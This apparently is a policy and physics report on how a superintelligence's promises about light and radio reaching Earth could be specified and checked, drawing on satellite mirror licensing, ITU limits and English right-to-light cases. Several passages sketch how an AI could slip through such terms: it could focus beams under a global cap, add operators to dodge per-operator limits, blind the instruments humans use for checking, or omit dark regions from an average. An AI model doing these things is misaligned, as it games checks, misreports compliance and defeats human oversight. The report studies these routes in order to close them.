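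No binding limit on visible light from orbit seems to exist anywhere. The IAU recommends that satellites stay fainter than magnitude 7, roughly the brightness of the faintest star a sharp eye can see, but operators are free to ignore this. Eärendil-1 would be hundreds of millions of times brighter than that to someone standing in its beam. The Bureau noted that state and local lighting rules might apply within the United States. Space lawyers cited in The News International's *FCC approvals can transform Earth's night sky, experts warn* (2026) said other countries could do little if the US regulator kept approving such satellites.

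On 6 August DarkSky and three other groups asked the full Commission to reverse the decision. They argue that the FCC has recognised in past rulings its authority over what satellites physically do, and that the Bureau called the effects minimal without knowing where the company would point the mirror. The Commission seems not to have ruled by early December 2026, and the mirror has not flown. Reflect Orbital had wanted its licence by February 2026, but David (2026), in *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*, put the first launch in 2027. The licence lasts two years once the satellite reaches orbit, which must happen by July 2032.

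### Bright on the ground, invisible in the average

A beam of reflected sunlight spreads because the Sun is a disc about half a degree wide. Rays from opposite edges of the Sun meet the mirror at slightly different angles and leave it at slightly different angles, so the patch of light on the ground grows with distance. Its width is at least 0.0093 times the distance to the mirror, or 5.6 kilometres from a height of 600 kilometres, and no change to the mirror's shape can make it smaller. For a mirror of area A at distance d, in metres, the light arriving is at most

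1,361 × A / (π × (0.00465 × d)²) watts per square metre.

For Eärendil-1 this gives 0.018 watts per square metre, or about 2 lux. Lux measures light as the human eye responds to it, and a full Moon high in the sky provides about 0.26 lux. *Atmospheric Light Pollution by Proposed Reflect Orbital Space Mirrors* (Kocifaj, Bakos and Kundracik, 2026) allows for the mirror's tilt, imperfect reflection and losses in the air, and gives 1.05 lux, about four full Moons. It uses the company's figure of 5 kilometres for the patch's width, which is slightly narrower than the Sun's apparent size allows from that height. At 5.6 kilometres the result would be about 0.8 lux, or three full Moons. The satellite would stay more than 45 degrees above the horizon for only about two and a half minutes per pass.

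The later mirrors would be 54 metres on a side and deliver nine times as much light, about the level of street lighting. Kocifaj and colleagues find that the sky from inside the patch would look as it does shortly after sunset, with no stars visible. From 14 kilometres away, most of the sky would still be brighter than under a full Moon. Four hundred such mirrors aimed at one patch would provide about 22 watts per square metre, close to the minimum that solar panels need to work. In an evenly spread fleet of 50,000, only about 85 would be as high in the sky as this calculation assumes, so the company would have to bunch their orbits or use mirrors nearer the horizon.

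The table compares these cases with the planet's total, before any losses. The last row is an invented case, discussed below.

| Case | Share of the Earth's sunlight | Added light, averaged over the globe (W/m²) | Effect on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eärendil-1 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Three or four full Moons |
| 50,000 mirrors, 18 metres wide | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00004 | As above, in many places |
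| 50,000 mirrors, 54 metres wide | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | Street lighting in many places, or weak daylight in a few |
| A thousandth of the Earth's sunlight, focused on 100 square kilometres | 10⁻³ | 0.34 | 1.7 million W/m² |

A yearly budget for the whole planet would miss the first three cases. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 per cent over its eleven-year cycle, nearly a thousand times as much as the larger fleet would add.

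Stray light from the mirrors would also brighten the night sky far from any beam. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) estimates that 5,000 of the larger mirrors would brighten a naturally dark sky by 20 to 30 per cent, and 50,000 by 200 to 300 per cent, even if none pointed near the observatory. These figures assume very poor mirrors, which put a tenth of their light into the beam and scatter the rest. Kocifaj and colleagues assume that 90 per cent goes into the beam, and *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) models Eärendil-1 as a flat mirror that reflects 96 per cent. If the mirrors scattered only a tenth of their light, 50,000 of them would brighten the sky by roughly 20 to 35 per cent. That would still be too much for the best observatories, which Hainaut considers unable to work under a sky brightened by 10 per cent.

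The evidence of harm to living things is less precise. Objectors gave the FCC a 2017 *Nature* paper on artificial light as a threat to pollination, and studies of migrating animals and of crops growing near sodium lamps in Ghana. DarkSky also points to research linking light at night with disturbed sleep rhythms, diabetes and heart disease. Most such studies concern lamps that shine for hours, often much more brightly than 1 lux. The Bureau answered that the studies do not show significant damage from a single satellite. That answer is reasonable for a mirror that passes in a few minutes, but it would be weaker for a fleet built to light the same place all night.

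Even weak light may matter. Many corals time their spawning by moonlight, which is dimmer than the beam from Eärendil-1. Growers stop chrysanthemums from flowering by switching on lamps in the middle of the night, because the plants respond to the length of unbroken darkness. Those lamps are brighter than any one of the planned mirrors, but a few dozen of the larger mirrors could match them. The mirrors would add so little energy compared with a day's sunshine that a limit on daily or yearly totals would permit it.

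### How tightly light can be focused

A superintelligence could build far more than 50,000 mirrors. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding sunlight equal to a thousandth of what the Earth intercepts to an area about the size of Paris. This comes to 0.34 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, a third of the 1-watt cap on added heat considered above for a swarm around the Sun. The target area, however, would receive an extra 1.7 megawatts per square metre, nearly 1,300 times full sunlight. A black surface there would reach about 2,000°C, well above the melting point of steel. A guarantee with only a global cap would allow three such beams at once.

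The laws of optics do limit how much sunlight mirrors can deliver. No part of a mirror can look brighter from the ground than the Sun does, so delivering more light takes mirrors that fill more of the sky. If they filled all of it, the ground would receive about 46,000 times ordinary sunlight, or 63 megawatts per square metre, which is what the Sun's surface emits. If mirrors or lenses could exceed that, sunlight could make an object hotter than the Sun's surface. Heat would then flow unaided from a cooler body to a hotter one, which thermodynamics forbids.

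Because of this limit, distance protects against mirrors. To supply 1.7 megawatts per square metre, mirrors would have to fill a patch of sky about 19 degrees across. At a height of 1,200 kilometres, they would form a sheet 400 kilometres wide, with about the area of England. At a million kilometres, the sheet would be 330,000 kilometres wide, and its light would cover a region 9,300 kilometres across. An AI kept outside a border at that distance could not use mirrors to burn one city without burning most of the hemisphere facing it.

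The limit does not apply to lasers, because their light is not an image of the Sun. An AI could power them with electricity generated from sunlight. A laser beam spreads through diffraction, the tendency of waves to fan out after passing through an opening, and a wider transmitter reduces this spread. With infrared light of one micrometre and a transmitter one kilometre wide, the spot at a distance of a million kilometres would be only about 2.4 metres across. A border that protects Earth from mirrors would therefore not protect it from lasers, and the guarantee would need a limit on what reaches Earth.

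### Dimming the Sun without changing the average

Reducing sunlight raises similar problems. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in November 2025 that a large constellation of AI satellites could prevent global warming by "making tiny adjustments in how much solar energy reached Earth", as quoted by Notebookcheck. Someone asked how such a system could treat hemispheres and seasons fairly, and who would control it. Musk's answer began with "yes", according to the vendor page Grengy Solar's *Musk Proposes PV-powered AI Satellite Network To Fight Global Warming* (2025). That does not settle much, because "fairly" could mean equal dimming, equal temperatures or equal harm, each of which would require different adjustments.

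In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites as orbital data centres (Fortune, 2026). They would make poor sunshades. A satellite in low orbit spends about half its time over the night side, where it shades nothing. To block one per cent of the Earth's sunlight, a million satellites would each need about 2.5 square kilometres of panels. SpaceX's fleet would be one of several. In July DarkSky and two allied groups asked the FCC for a single environmental review of all the proposed orbital data centres, in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). That review would address the cumulative effects that the Bureau set aside when it considered Eärendil-1 alone.

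By September 2026 Musk was proposing to put shades in a more suitable place, the Lagrange points of the Earth and Sun, according to Business Today (2026). An object at these points can keep pace with the Earth using little fuel. One lies directly between the Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. A disc there about 1,400 kilometres across would hide one per cent of the Sun's face and would sit outside the million-kilometre border used as an example earlier.

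The Sun's width blurs shadows just as it blurs beams. The shadow of a shade at that Lagrange point would be at least 14,000 kilometres wide, wider than the Earth, so an AI could not use it to darken one country. A shade 600 kilometres up could darken a patch a few kilometres across, but only briefly as it passed. A distant shade could block more sunlight in some seasons than in others by turning edge-on to the Sun for part of the year.

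Changes of that kind can matter even when the yearly total stays the same. About 9,000 years ago, the Earth was closest to the Sun in the northern summer rather than in January as it is now. July sunlight was about 7 per cent stronger than today and January sunlight correspondingly weaker, but the yearly total was almost the same. Summer rains reached much farther into North Africa, and large parts of the Sahara had lakes and grassland. An AI that used shades to move a similar share of sunlight between seasons would keep any promise about yearly totals, but farmers who depend on the monsoon could lose their rain.

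A promise about the average temperature would have a similar gap, because humans could not judge the arrangement from that number alone. Carbon dioxide traps heat day and night in every season, whereas a shade blocks the most sunlight in the tropics and in summer, when there is most to block. In climate models where uniform dimming cancels the average warming from carbon dioxide, the tropics typically end up slightly cooler and the poles warmer than before, with less rain overall because sunlight at the surface drives evaporation. Many regions would probably still be closer to their old climate than if the warming had gone ahead, so this is not a decisive objection to sunshades.

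An AI could also do harm by removing a shade it had run for decades while humans kept emitting carbon dioxide. Much of the warming that the shade had masked would arrive within a few years. The Earth would be receiving its natural amount of sunlight during those years, so under a guarantee that defines that amount as safe, the removal would count as a return to compliance. Any permission to build a shade should therefore include a schedule for removing it.

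### Limits by place, hour and direction

The groups opposing Eärendil-1 have come closest to drafting suitable terms. They have proposed 16 conditions in case the FCC upholds the licence, including a cap on brightness on the ground, advance notice of where and when the beam will fall, and no lighting after local midnight or during peak bird migration without specific justification. Independent measurers would publish the actual brightness, and the company would have to stop automatically if it exceeded the predicted level. The mirror would also need a way to fold up or defocus quickly. Most of these conditions could carry over to a guarantee from a superintelligence. The exception is the automatic stop, because it relies on the restrained party to carry it out.

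Limits for each place are easier to check than a global total. No instrument could detect an extra millionth in the planet's sunlight, but a cheap light meter can detect 1 lux at night, and so can a person looking up. Humans could build the meters themselves. Putting one in every 5.6-kilometre-wide patch of land would take about six million, a large but achievable number. The oceans would be harder to cover, and a laser spot 2.4 metres wide could fall between the meters unless someone noticed light scattered from the beam by the air.

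Limits have to cover several timescales. A one per cent tolerance on the yearly average would allow three and a half days of complete darkness over the whole planet. An hourly limit that followed the Sun's expected strength for the date and place would rule that out, and would also prevent an AI from moving sunlight between seasons. It would not be enough against a beam, because one second of the 1.7-megawatt beam would cause severe burns and start fires, yet averages only about 470 watts per square metre over an hour, less than ordinary sunshine. The text would also need a limit on the momentary peak and a much lower cap for the night.

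A limit by direction would restrict how much light may come from any small part of the sky other than the Sun and Moon. It would apply to mirrors and lasers before they became bright enough to damage anything on the ground. It would also make the source easier to identify, because a camera that records the light's direction can often show which object it came from. The IAU's magnitude 7 limit is of this kind, but it applies to each satellite separately, so it also needs a limit on the total. Hainaut calculates that a million satellites at magnitude 7 would spoil 6 to 16 per cent of the image area in long exposures at a major observatory in Chile, even well after nightfall.

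The terms also have to allow for requests from humans, such as rescue teams who might want a mirror or a government that might want a shade. DarkSky's conditions would require documented consent from state, local and tribal governments in the places affected. Deciding who is affected is difficult, because the glow from a single large mirror would change the night up to about 30 kilometres away, well beyond the area the customer had paid to light.

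## International limits on radio power from satellites

The Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have for decades capped the radio power that satellites may deliver at the Earth's surface, wherever the satellites are. The ITU is a United Nations agency, and its 194 member states revise the treaty about every four years. No treaty limits the visible light that satellites may shine on the Earth, but a mirror in space would need terms much like these. The Regulations are the closest law in force to a flux budget, but they contain only caps, so they offer no model for a guaranteed minimum such as a floor on sunlight.

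### Limits by frequency and angle

Article 21 of the Regulations limits power flux density, the radio power that arrives on each square metre. The limit depends on the signal's frequency and its angle above the horizon. According to an ITU table, an Earth-observation satellite transmitting between 8,025 and 8,500 megahertz may deliver at most 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square metre when it is within 5 degrees of the horizon. The limit rises steadily between 5 and 25 degrees, and above 25 degrees it is ten times higher. Engineers write these limits as −150 and −140 decibels, on a scale where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

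The angle matters because the caps protect radio links between towers on the ground. The towers' dishes point almost horizontally at one another, so a signal from low in the sky can go straight into them.

Each cap applies to any 4-kilohertz slice of the spectrum. The band in this example holds almost 120,000 slices. If the treaty capped only the total for the band, an operator could put all the permitted power into one slice and drown out whoever was using it. The narrow bands suggested earlier for visible light serve the same purpose.

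### Adding up one operator's satellites

Article 21 mostly deals with one satellite at a time. In the 1990s companies planned large fleets in low orbits that would share frequencies with geostationary satellites, which circle above the equator once a day and so stay at one spot in the sky. A dish can point permanently at that spot, but low satellites keep passing near its line of sight, and many may be in view at once.

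ITU's *Article 22 Space services* therefore limits equivalent power flux density (EPFD). This is the summed flux from all of a system's satellites that the dish can see, with each satellite weighted by how sensitive the dish is in its direction:

EPFD = 10 log₁₀ Σ [ Pᵢ × Gₜ(θᵢ) / (4π dᵢ²) × Gᵣ(φᵢ) / Gᵣ,max ]

Pᵢ is the power of satellite i in watts within a chosen slice of spectrum. Gₜ(θᵢ) is the factor by which its antenna concentrates that power towards the dish, which lies at an angle θᵢ from the antenna's axis. Dividing their product by 4πdᵢ², the area of a sphere whose radius is the distance to the satellite, gives the flux that arrives. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity at φᵢ degrees from its own axis, divided by its peak sensitivity.

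Two identical satellites might each transmit 12.6 microwatts in a 40-kilohertz band, through an antenna that concentrates the power 1,000 times towards a dish 60 centimetres wide. At the frequencies in question, such a dish has about a hundredth of its peak sensitivity 4 degrees off its axis and about a thousandth at 10 degrees.

| Satellite | Distance (km) | Flux arriving (W/m²) | Angle off the dish's axis | Sensitivity | Weighted flux (W/m²) |
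|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10° | 1/1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| B | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4° | 1/100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Total | | | | | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The total is −174.6 decibels. Satellite B contributes most of it because it is closer to where the dish is pointing, even though its signal arrives a quarter as strong.

Whether this is legal depends on how long it lasts. For a dish of this size between 10.7 and 11.7 gigahertz, the EPFD may exceed −174 decibels for at most 10 per cent of the time and −170.8 for at most 1 per cent, and it may never exceed −160. The treaty joins these points with straight lines on a graph, which allows −174.6 for about a quarter of the time. If satellite B lined up exactly with the dish, its weighted flux would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square metre, two and a half times the absolute cap. Operators avoid this by not transmitting to an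 area from satellites that appear too close to the geostationary ones.

Besides capping peak brightness, a limit on moving mirrors could cap the share of time that a place receives weaker light, to stop that light from returning too often. The EPFD limits also count signals that a satellite reflects, and any country may agree to higher levels on its own territory. According to an ITU seminar paper, fixed limits are practical because they let low-orbit systems protect geostationary systems without negotiating with each one.

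The same article protects a zone on the far side of the Moon, made up of the surface and adjacent space that the Moon shields from transmissions made within 100,000 kilometres of the Earth's centre. It bans transmissions that would disturb radio astronomy there, except on frequencies needed for space research and for operating spacecraft. Spacecraft may still enter the zone and land, because the rule restricts only transmissions.

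### Checking the operator's own figures

Operators show mainly by calculation that they meet the EPFD limits. An operator files a description of its system with the ITU, including the most power it will send in each direction. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau then runs software that simulates the system and compares the result with the limits. Transfinite, which makes one such program, confirms in *Visualyse EPFD* that the inputs come from the operator's filing.

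The software can check whether the declared design would comply, but not whether the operator built that design or runs it as declared. A second set of limits in Article 22 applies to the EPFD reaching dishes in use, and an operator that exceeds those is in violation even if its filing passed. Such a violation is harder to prove, because some of the limits allow a given level for only 0.003 per cent of the time, or 16 minutes a year, and a monitor might have to watch for months.

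Both sides of the industry distrust the software, and their complaints appear in *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), an order from the FCC, which licensed the mirror satellite Eärendil-1. Amazon, which is building a low-orbit fleet, says the ITU's method assumes unrealistically sensitive dishes and so overstates some interference by 7.7 decibels, a factor of about six. Viasat, which runs geostationary satellites, says the method may understate interference, and that operators exploit it by submitting multiple filings that do not capture the whole system. Since the main limits apply to each system separately, splitting one system into several could multiply what it may transmit. The FCC considered writing its own software but judged this costly, slow and partly duplicative.

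Humans dealing with a superintelligence would be in a much weaker position than Viasat, because they might not understand the design in the filing. A guarantee should therefore make the measured level the legal test and treat any filing as a forecast, useful mainly as early warning.

### Many operators, each within its limit

If ten systems each deliver the maximum allowed for one, the total is ten times that limit. The treaty therefore also caps the combined EPFD of all systems. If a country running geostationary satellites finds that the total may be too high, the countries responsible for the low-orbit systems are supposed to reduce it together. Governments adopted the combined cap more than 25 years ago but still have not settled how to apply it among operators.

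In 2026 the FCC decided not to set its own U.S. combined limit. It argued that nobody had proposed a specific figure or submitted a study to support one. It also expected the real total to be lower than simple addition would give, because operators already avoid interfering with one another. Finally, it did not want to keep out new companies over a problem that might never arise. The point about addition is reasonable for brief peaks, which rarely coincide, but weaker for the low-level signals that each system sends most of the time.

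There are similar doubts about the limits that protect links on the ground. AT&T and others told the FCC that in the lower of the two main satellite bands, the cap for each satellite stays the same no matter how many satellites there are. The FCC agreed that new studies might be warranted but noted that the companies asking for them had not started any.

The number of satellites could grow enormously. By November 2025 the ITU had received filings for about 1.8 million, according to informal information that *SNIFFLES I* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026) attributes to its filing branch. Many of these satellites will never fly. A year later the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites carrying data centres (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

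A civilisation of AIs could get around a cap on each operator by adding more operators. The guarantee would need a cap on the total that reaches the Earth and a rule agreed in advance for who must cut back when the total is too high. Otherwise, each AI could truthfully say that it was within its own limit.

### The dispute over loosening the limits

Governments adopted the EPFD limits in 2000, basing them on systems that companies had proposed in the 1990s. In April 2025 the FCC opened a review at SpaceX's request. The FCC granted SpaceX and Amazon waivers early in 2026, and on 30 April it replaced the limits within the United States.

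The new rules limit the effect on the geostationary service instead of the power that arrives. A low-orbit system may reduce the average amount of data a geostationary link carries by up to 3 per cent and make the link unavailable for up to an extra 0.1 per cent of the time. For links that cannot adapt to interference, such as television broadcasts, a limit on interference relative to background noise replaces the 3 per cent rule. Low-orbit satellites must also stay at least 3 degrees away from the geostationary ones, as seen from the dish. These rules apply unless the operators agree on different terms.

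SpaceX and Amazon argued that the old limits protected geostationary satellites far more than necessary. Starlink, SpaceX's internet fleet, at first met the limits by using only one satellite at a time to serve an area on a given frequency. Under the new rules it could use eight, which might increase capacity up to eightfold. SpaceX tested such arrangements in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana. In one test, with eight beams kept 4 degrees from the geostationary satellites, a geostationary link lost less than about 0.7 per cent of its data rate. In Colombia, a link was unavailable for about an extra 0.05 per cent of the time.

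Opponents replied that the tests covered only one of the two main bands, did not include a full year of rain, and used dishes where the geostationary signal was strongest. The satellite television company DIRECTV asked for independent testing, but the FCC declined because it thought such tests would strain its resources and might not change the result. The FCC also pointed out that nobody else had submitted measurements, although two objectors, SES and Eutelsat, run non-geostationary systems and could have made their own. That criticism is fair, but the only field measurements in the record came from the company that wanted the limits removed.

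Eutelsat also objected to the use of an average. It calculated that a customer could lose 13.6 per cent of capacity for about 15 minutes every day under the 3 per cent rule. The FCC called this a combination of unlikely events, because both operators would have to need all their capacity at once and the customer's dish would have to be prone to interference. SES argued that nobody could tell in practice whether a system was exceeding the new limits, and the FCC answered that the old ones had the same problem. Operators must submit technical analyses showing that they will comply, but they may start transmitting before the FCC has ruled on them, as long as they cause no harmful interference.

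A limit on effects would address what people care about, but a limit on the flux itself would prevent an AI from arguing that humans should adapt. Under a limit on effects, an AI could make that argument because the effect of a given flux depends partly on the person receiving it. The FCC noted repeatedly that geostationary operators could reduce interference by choosing less sensitive dishes. An AI that dimmed the Sun could similarly argue that farmers should plant crops that need less light.

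Elsewhere the old limits still apply, and the FCC requires operators to meet them in Canada and Mexico unless those countries agree otherwise. The treaty is unlikely to change soon. At the last World Radiocommunication Conference, in 2023, governments rejected a request by ten countries, including the United States, to put the EPFD limits on the agenda for 2027, and asked only for studies "without any regulatory consequences".

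The 2027 conference will take place in China. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) want the United States to use it to promote newer sharing rules and open more frequencies to satellites. SatNews reported in *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026) that the US government had settled its positions on 20 agenda items by late November. One proposal would give satellites a band right next to 1,400–1,427 megahertz, where astronomers observe hydrogen and the treaty forbids all transmissions.

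### Radiation from satellites' electronics

All these limits apply to signals that satellites transmit deliberately, but onboard computers and power converters also leak radio waves, as a badly shielded appliance does. Di Vruno, Winkel and colleagues detected such leakage from Starlink satellites with a large array of antennas in the Netherlands (*Unintended electromagnetic radiation from Starlink satellites detected with LOFAR*, 2023).

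*Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (Bassa, Di Vruno and colleagues, 2024) reports two one-hour observations made with the same telescope in July 2024. Between 56 and 66 megahertz, the newer satellites produced 15 to 1,300 janskys. A jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre for each hertz of bandwidth, and many of the objects astronomers study produce only a few janskys. In a protected band around 150 megahertz, the standard newer model was on average 32 times as bright as the first generation. Even the older satellites each leaked more in that band than a satellite in a fleet of 4,408 could if the fleet as a whole were to stay within the ITU's recommended threshold.

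*The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski, 2025) reports the detection of 1,806 Starlink satellites over about 29 days in Western Australia, 703 of them in the protected band around 150 megahertz. The observations used a prototype station for the SKA-Low telescope, which astronomers plan to use to study the period when the first stars formed. Interference of a thousandth of a jansky could spoil that work, and Starlink's average across the sky was about 93 janskys. Even so, 1,300 janskys spread over 10 megahertz is about 10¹⁹ times weaker than sunlight.

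Bassa and colleagues think the leakage falls outside the treaty's rules, which concern transmissions and their by-products. Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the rules cover it, because one article requires governments to prevent harmful interference from "electrical apparatus or installations of any kind". They accept that other readings are legitimate, and that the rule has little practical force without an agreed definition, a way to measure satellites in orbit, numerical limits and a means of enforcement. SpaceX has cooperated with astronomers and now tests satellites for leakage before launch, but some leakage appears only in orbit.

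These measurements suggest that a guarantee could be checked independently. SpaceX supplied the satellites' positions for the first Dutch study, but Bassa and colleagues later used a public catalogue based on US Space Force tracking instead. Indermuehle and Lourenço identified satellites by comparing the frequency shift caused by each satellite's motion with the shift expected from its predicted orbit. Signals can still be attributed to the wrong source. Grigg and colleagues detected radio signals from four satellites that turned out to be reflected broadcasts from an FM station about 300 kilometres away.

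A follow-up study, *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (Indermuehle, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), derives a limit for each satellite from the total interference that telescopes can tolerate. It reports that Starlink already exceeds the ITU's thresholds in two protected bands. Present satellites exceed the limit that would protect single telescopes from a fleet of 300,000 satellites by factors of a hundred to about 30 million. Such a limit has to fall whenever the fleet grows, which would avoid the problem of many operators each using a full allowance.

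The same study finds that satellites can also disrupt the networks of radio telescopes that track the Earth's rotation by observing distant galaxies. Satellite navigation needs the planet's exact rotation angle, and no other method can determine it. Starlink's signals to mobile phones produce an unwanted copy at twice their frequency, which already exceeds the threshold for these networks in 68 per cent of the sky and time observed. With 300,000 satellites, the figure would reach 100 per cent. An AI could likewise interfere with the instruments that humans use to check its other promises, using far too little power to harm anyone directly. A flux budget would therefore need separate, much lower caps at the frequencies those instruments use, and the caps would have to cover everything a machine emits, not only its transmissions.

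## The English right to light

Unlike the treaty limits on satellite signals, English property law sets a minimum, an amount of daylight that the owner of a building can enforce against the neighbours. A neighbour can breach it without entering the property, by putting up a tall building across the street. The owner then sues for nuisance, as people do over noise and smells, rather than for trespass.

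Owners usually acquire the right through long use. Under the Prescription Act 1832, a building gains it once daylight has reached its windows across a neighbour's land for twenty years without interruption. The right covers only the part of the sky that was open throughout. If a neighbour pulls down a tower, the owner of the rooms behind it has no claim to the extra light for another twenty years. Owners also have to act promptly, because a claim under the Act fails once something has interrupted the light for a year.

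Judges long disagreed about how much light the right protected. One line of cases held that twenty years' enjoyment gave an owner a permanent right to the same amount of light, according to a Privy Council judgment published by Indian Kanoon. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that view in *Colls v Home and Colonial Stores Ltd* (1904) and overturned the injunction that lower courts had granted the company to forbid the obstruction. A new building is unlawful only if it leaves a home uncomfortable, or business premises less useful than before, by "the ordinary notions of mankind". The test therefore depends on how much light remains rather than how much was lost. The High Court's *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025), the main recent case, traces this rule to the public interest in progress and development.

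How much light a building's owner is entitled to depends on what the building is for. In Allen v Greenwood (1979, reported in Estates Gazette), neighbours blocked some of the light to a greenhouse that its owners had used for more than twenty years. The Court of Appeal held that the owners were entitled to enough light to grow plants, which is far more than a person needs for reading.

### The Waldram method

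Ordinary notions are hard to measure, so in the 1920s the surveyor Percy Waldram devised a substitute that surveyors still use. It has four steps:

1. Draw a plan of the room at desk height, 85 centimetres above the floor.
2. At each point on the plan, work out the sky factor. This is the light that arrives directly from the visible part of the sky, as a share of what the same point would receive outdoors from a whole sky of even brightness.
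3. Draw a line through the points where the sky factor is 0.2 per cent. Waldram called it the "grumble line", because an ordinary person beyond it was liable to complain.
4. Measure how much of the room lies on the window side of the line. If it is at least half, surveyors treat the whole room as adequately lit.

The threshold came from tests in which groups of people judged where in a room they could still work. They needed about one lumen per square foot, or 10.8 lux. That is 0.2 per cent of the roughly 5,400 lux that a dull sky provides outdoors.

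An invented room shows how the method works. It is 6 metres deep, with a window along the whole of its outer wall, and the top of the window is 1.5 metres above desk height. Another building stands 15 metres from the window. If the window and the building opposite are both very long, the sky factor at any desk is

½ × (cos a − cos b),

where a is the angle from the desk up to the roof opposite and b is the angle up to the top of the window. Suppose the roof is 6 metres above desk height. In the middle of the room, 3 metres from the window, a is 18.4 degrees and b is 26.6 degrees. The sky factor is ½ × (0.9487 − 0.8944), or 2.7 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for taller buildings.

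| Roof opposite, above desk height | Distance from window to 0.2% line | Share of room well lit | Sky factor in the middle of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m (old building) | 4.7 m | 78% | 2.7% |
| 8.8 m (tallest that passes) | 3.0 m | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 m (new building) | 2.6 m | 43% | 0 |

The 10-metre building fails the test, but the neighbour could add 2.8 metres to the old building and pass. A desk one metre from the window would then lose only about a sixth of its direct skylight, but a desk in the middle of the room would lose more than nine tenths. Even after a breach, the law treats the neighbour as entitled to impose that loss. In Cooper, both sides' experts agreed that the baseline for judging whether a loss was noticeable was the light left by the largest building the developer could lawfully have put up, not the light the residents had before.

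A guarantee of enough sunlight for ordinary life would likewise let an AI take everything above that level. It might take 3 per cent of the Earth's sunlight, replace the lost warmth with greenhouse gases, and argue that people were as comfortable as before. Ideas about how much light is enough can also change. In 1967 a judge found a breach even though 51.27 per cent of a room was still well lit, partly because he thought attitudes to light had changed, according to isurv's *Ough v King*. That change favoured the owner, but people born under a dimmer Sun might come to expect less. A minimum set at today's measured sunlight, with an allowance for natural variation, would be safer.

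### Cooper v Ludgate House

In December 2022, the developer Native Land completed Arbor, a 19-storey office block near the south bank of the Thames in London. It is part of Bankside Yards, a planned group of eight large buildings. Kevin Cooper and a couple, Stephen and Jennifer Powell, owned flats nearby, across a railway line. They asked the High Court to order the demolition of a substantial part of Arbor, or award damages instead.

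The residents' surveyor, Ian Absolon, relied on the Waldram method. The developer's surveyor, Gordon Ingram, called it outdated, although his own firm had used it to work out which neighbours might have claims. The method assumes an evenly bright sky, which is unrealistic even on a cloudy day. It also makes no separate allowance for reflected light or for losses through glass, which Waldram thought would roughly cancel out. Experts now consider 25 lux a more realistic requirement than 10.8. These choices can greatly change the result. In an example from a textbook the judge cited, a room that is 44.7 per cent well lit under Waldram could be as much as 99.8 per cent well lit after all the adjustments Ingram favoured.

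Ingram preferred median daylight illuminance, a measure that planners use for new buildings. Software estimates the light at points on a grid from local weather records and the room's shape and surfaces. A bedroom passes if half of the points reach 100 lux for at least half of the year's daylight hours. The table gives each expert's results for the two main bedrooms, without and with Arbor.

| Bedroom and expert | Waldram: share well lit (50% needed) | Median daylight (100 lux needed) |
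|---|---|---|
| Powells, developer's expert | 56% → 35% | 149 → 97 lux |
| Powells, residents' expert | 54% → 34% | 135 → 86 lux |
| Cooper, developer's expert | 48% → 35% | 125 → 95 lux |
| Cooper, residents' expert | 38% → 29% | 70 → 52 lux |

With Arbor in place, both bedrooms failed both tests, even on the developer's figures. Ingram still thought the light sufficient, dismissing the shortfalls of 3 and 5 lux as marginal and relying on his reading of colour-coded images of the rooms. Mr Justice Fancourt found "a significant element of cherry picking" in this. The judge also pointed out that the 100-lux target was already lenient. The European standard behind it requires 300 lux over half the room and 100 lux over 95 per cent, but the British version requires only 100 lux over half. Surveyors leave out a 30-centimetre strip around the edge, so in a bedroom 3 metres square, only 32 per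 cent of the floor has to reach the target.

Deciding which parts of a room to count affected the results as much as the choice of formula. Ingram's scores for Cooper's bedroom were higher largely because he left out a built-in wardrobe and the space around the door. In the Powells' open-plan living room, he treated the kitchen end as a separate room, and the rest then passed both tests. The judge rejected this and found that the room as a whole had too little light. An AI could similarly overstate how much light a planet receives by leaving the darkest regions out of the average.

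The tests agreed once the judge had corrected for such choices, so he did not have to decide which was better. He kept Waldram as the standard because surveyors had used it for about a century, but thought the newer measures could help in marginal cases. Tregenza and Mardaljevic (2018), two lighting researchers, argue that a good standard has few conditions, which different assessors can check at reasonable cost with consistent results. Waldram's geometry comes close to this, and surveyors can apply it to drawings before anyone builds. Ingram's images needed expert interpretation, and two experts disagreed about them. Humans should be especially wary of a measure that only a superintelligence can interpret.

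### Light that a neighbour can withdraw

The hardest legal question in Cooper was which light to count. Neither flat was short of daylight at trial, because much of the land between the flats and Arbor was still empty. But in January 2022 the local council had used a planning power that let the developer build on that land despite rights to light, if compensation was paid. The decision did not protect Arbor, because it was already standing.

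The developer argued that the light crossing the empty land should count until someone blocked it. The Powells accepted that they would have no claim if it did. Cooper's bedroom would then have easily passed the median daylight test, with 195 lux, but failed the Waldram test on Absolon's figures, with 43 per cent. The High Court would have found that the bedroom probably had too little light, but that this was not a nuisance because the rest of the flat was so well lit.

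Instead, the judge ruled that light does not count if the owner has no effective way to protect it. That was new law, and it meant Arbor infringed the residents' rights even though they still had good light for the time being.

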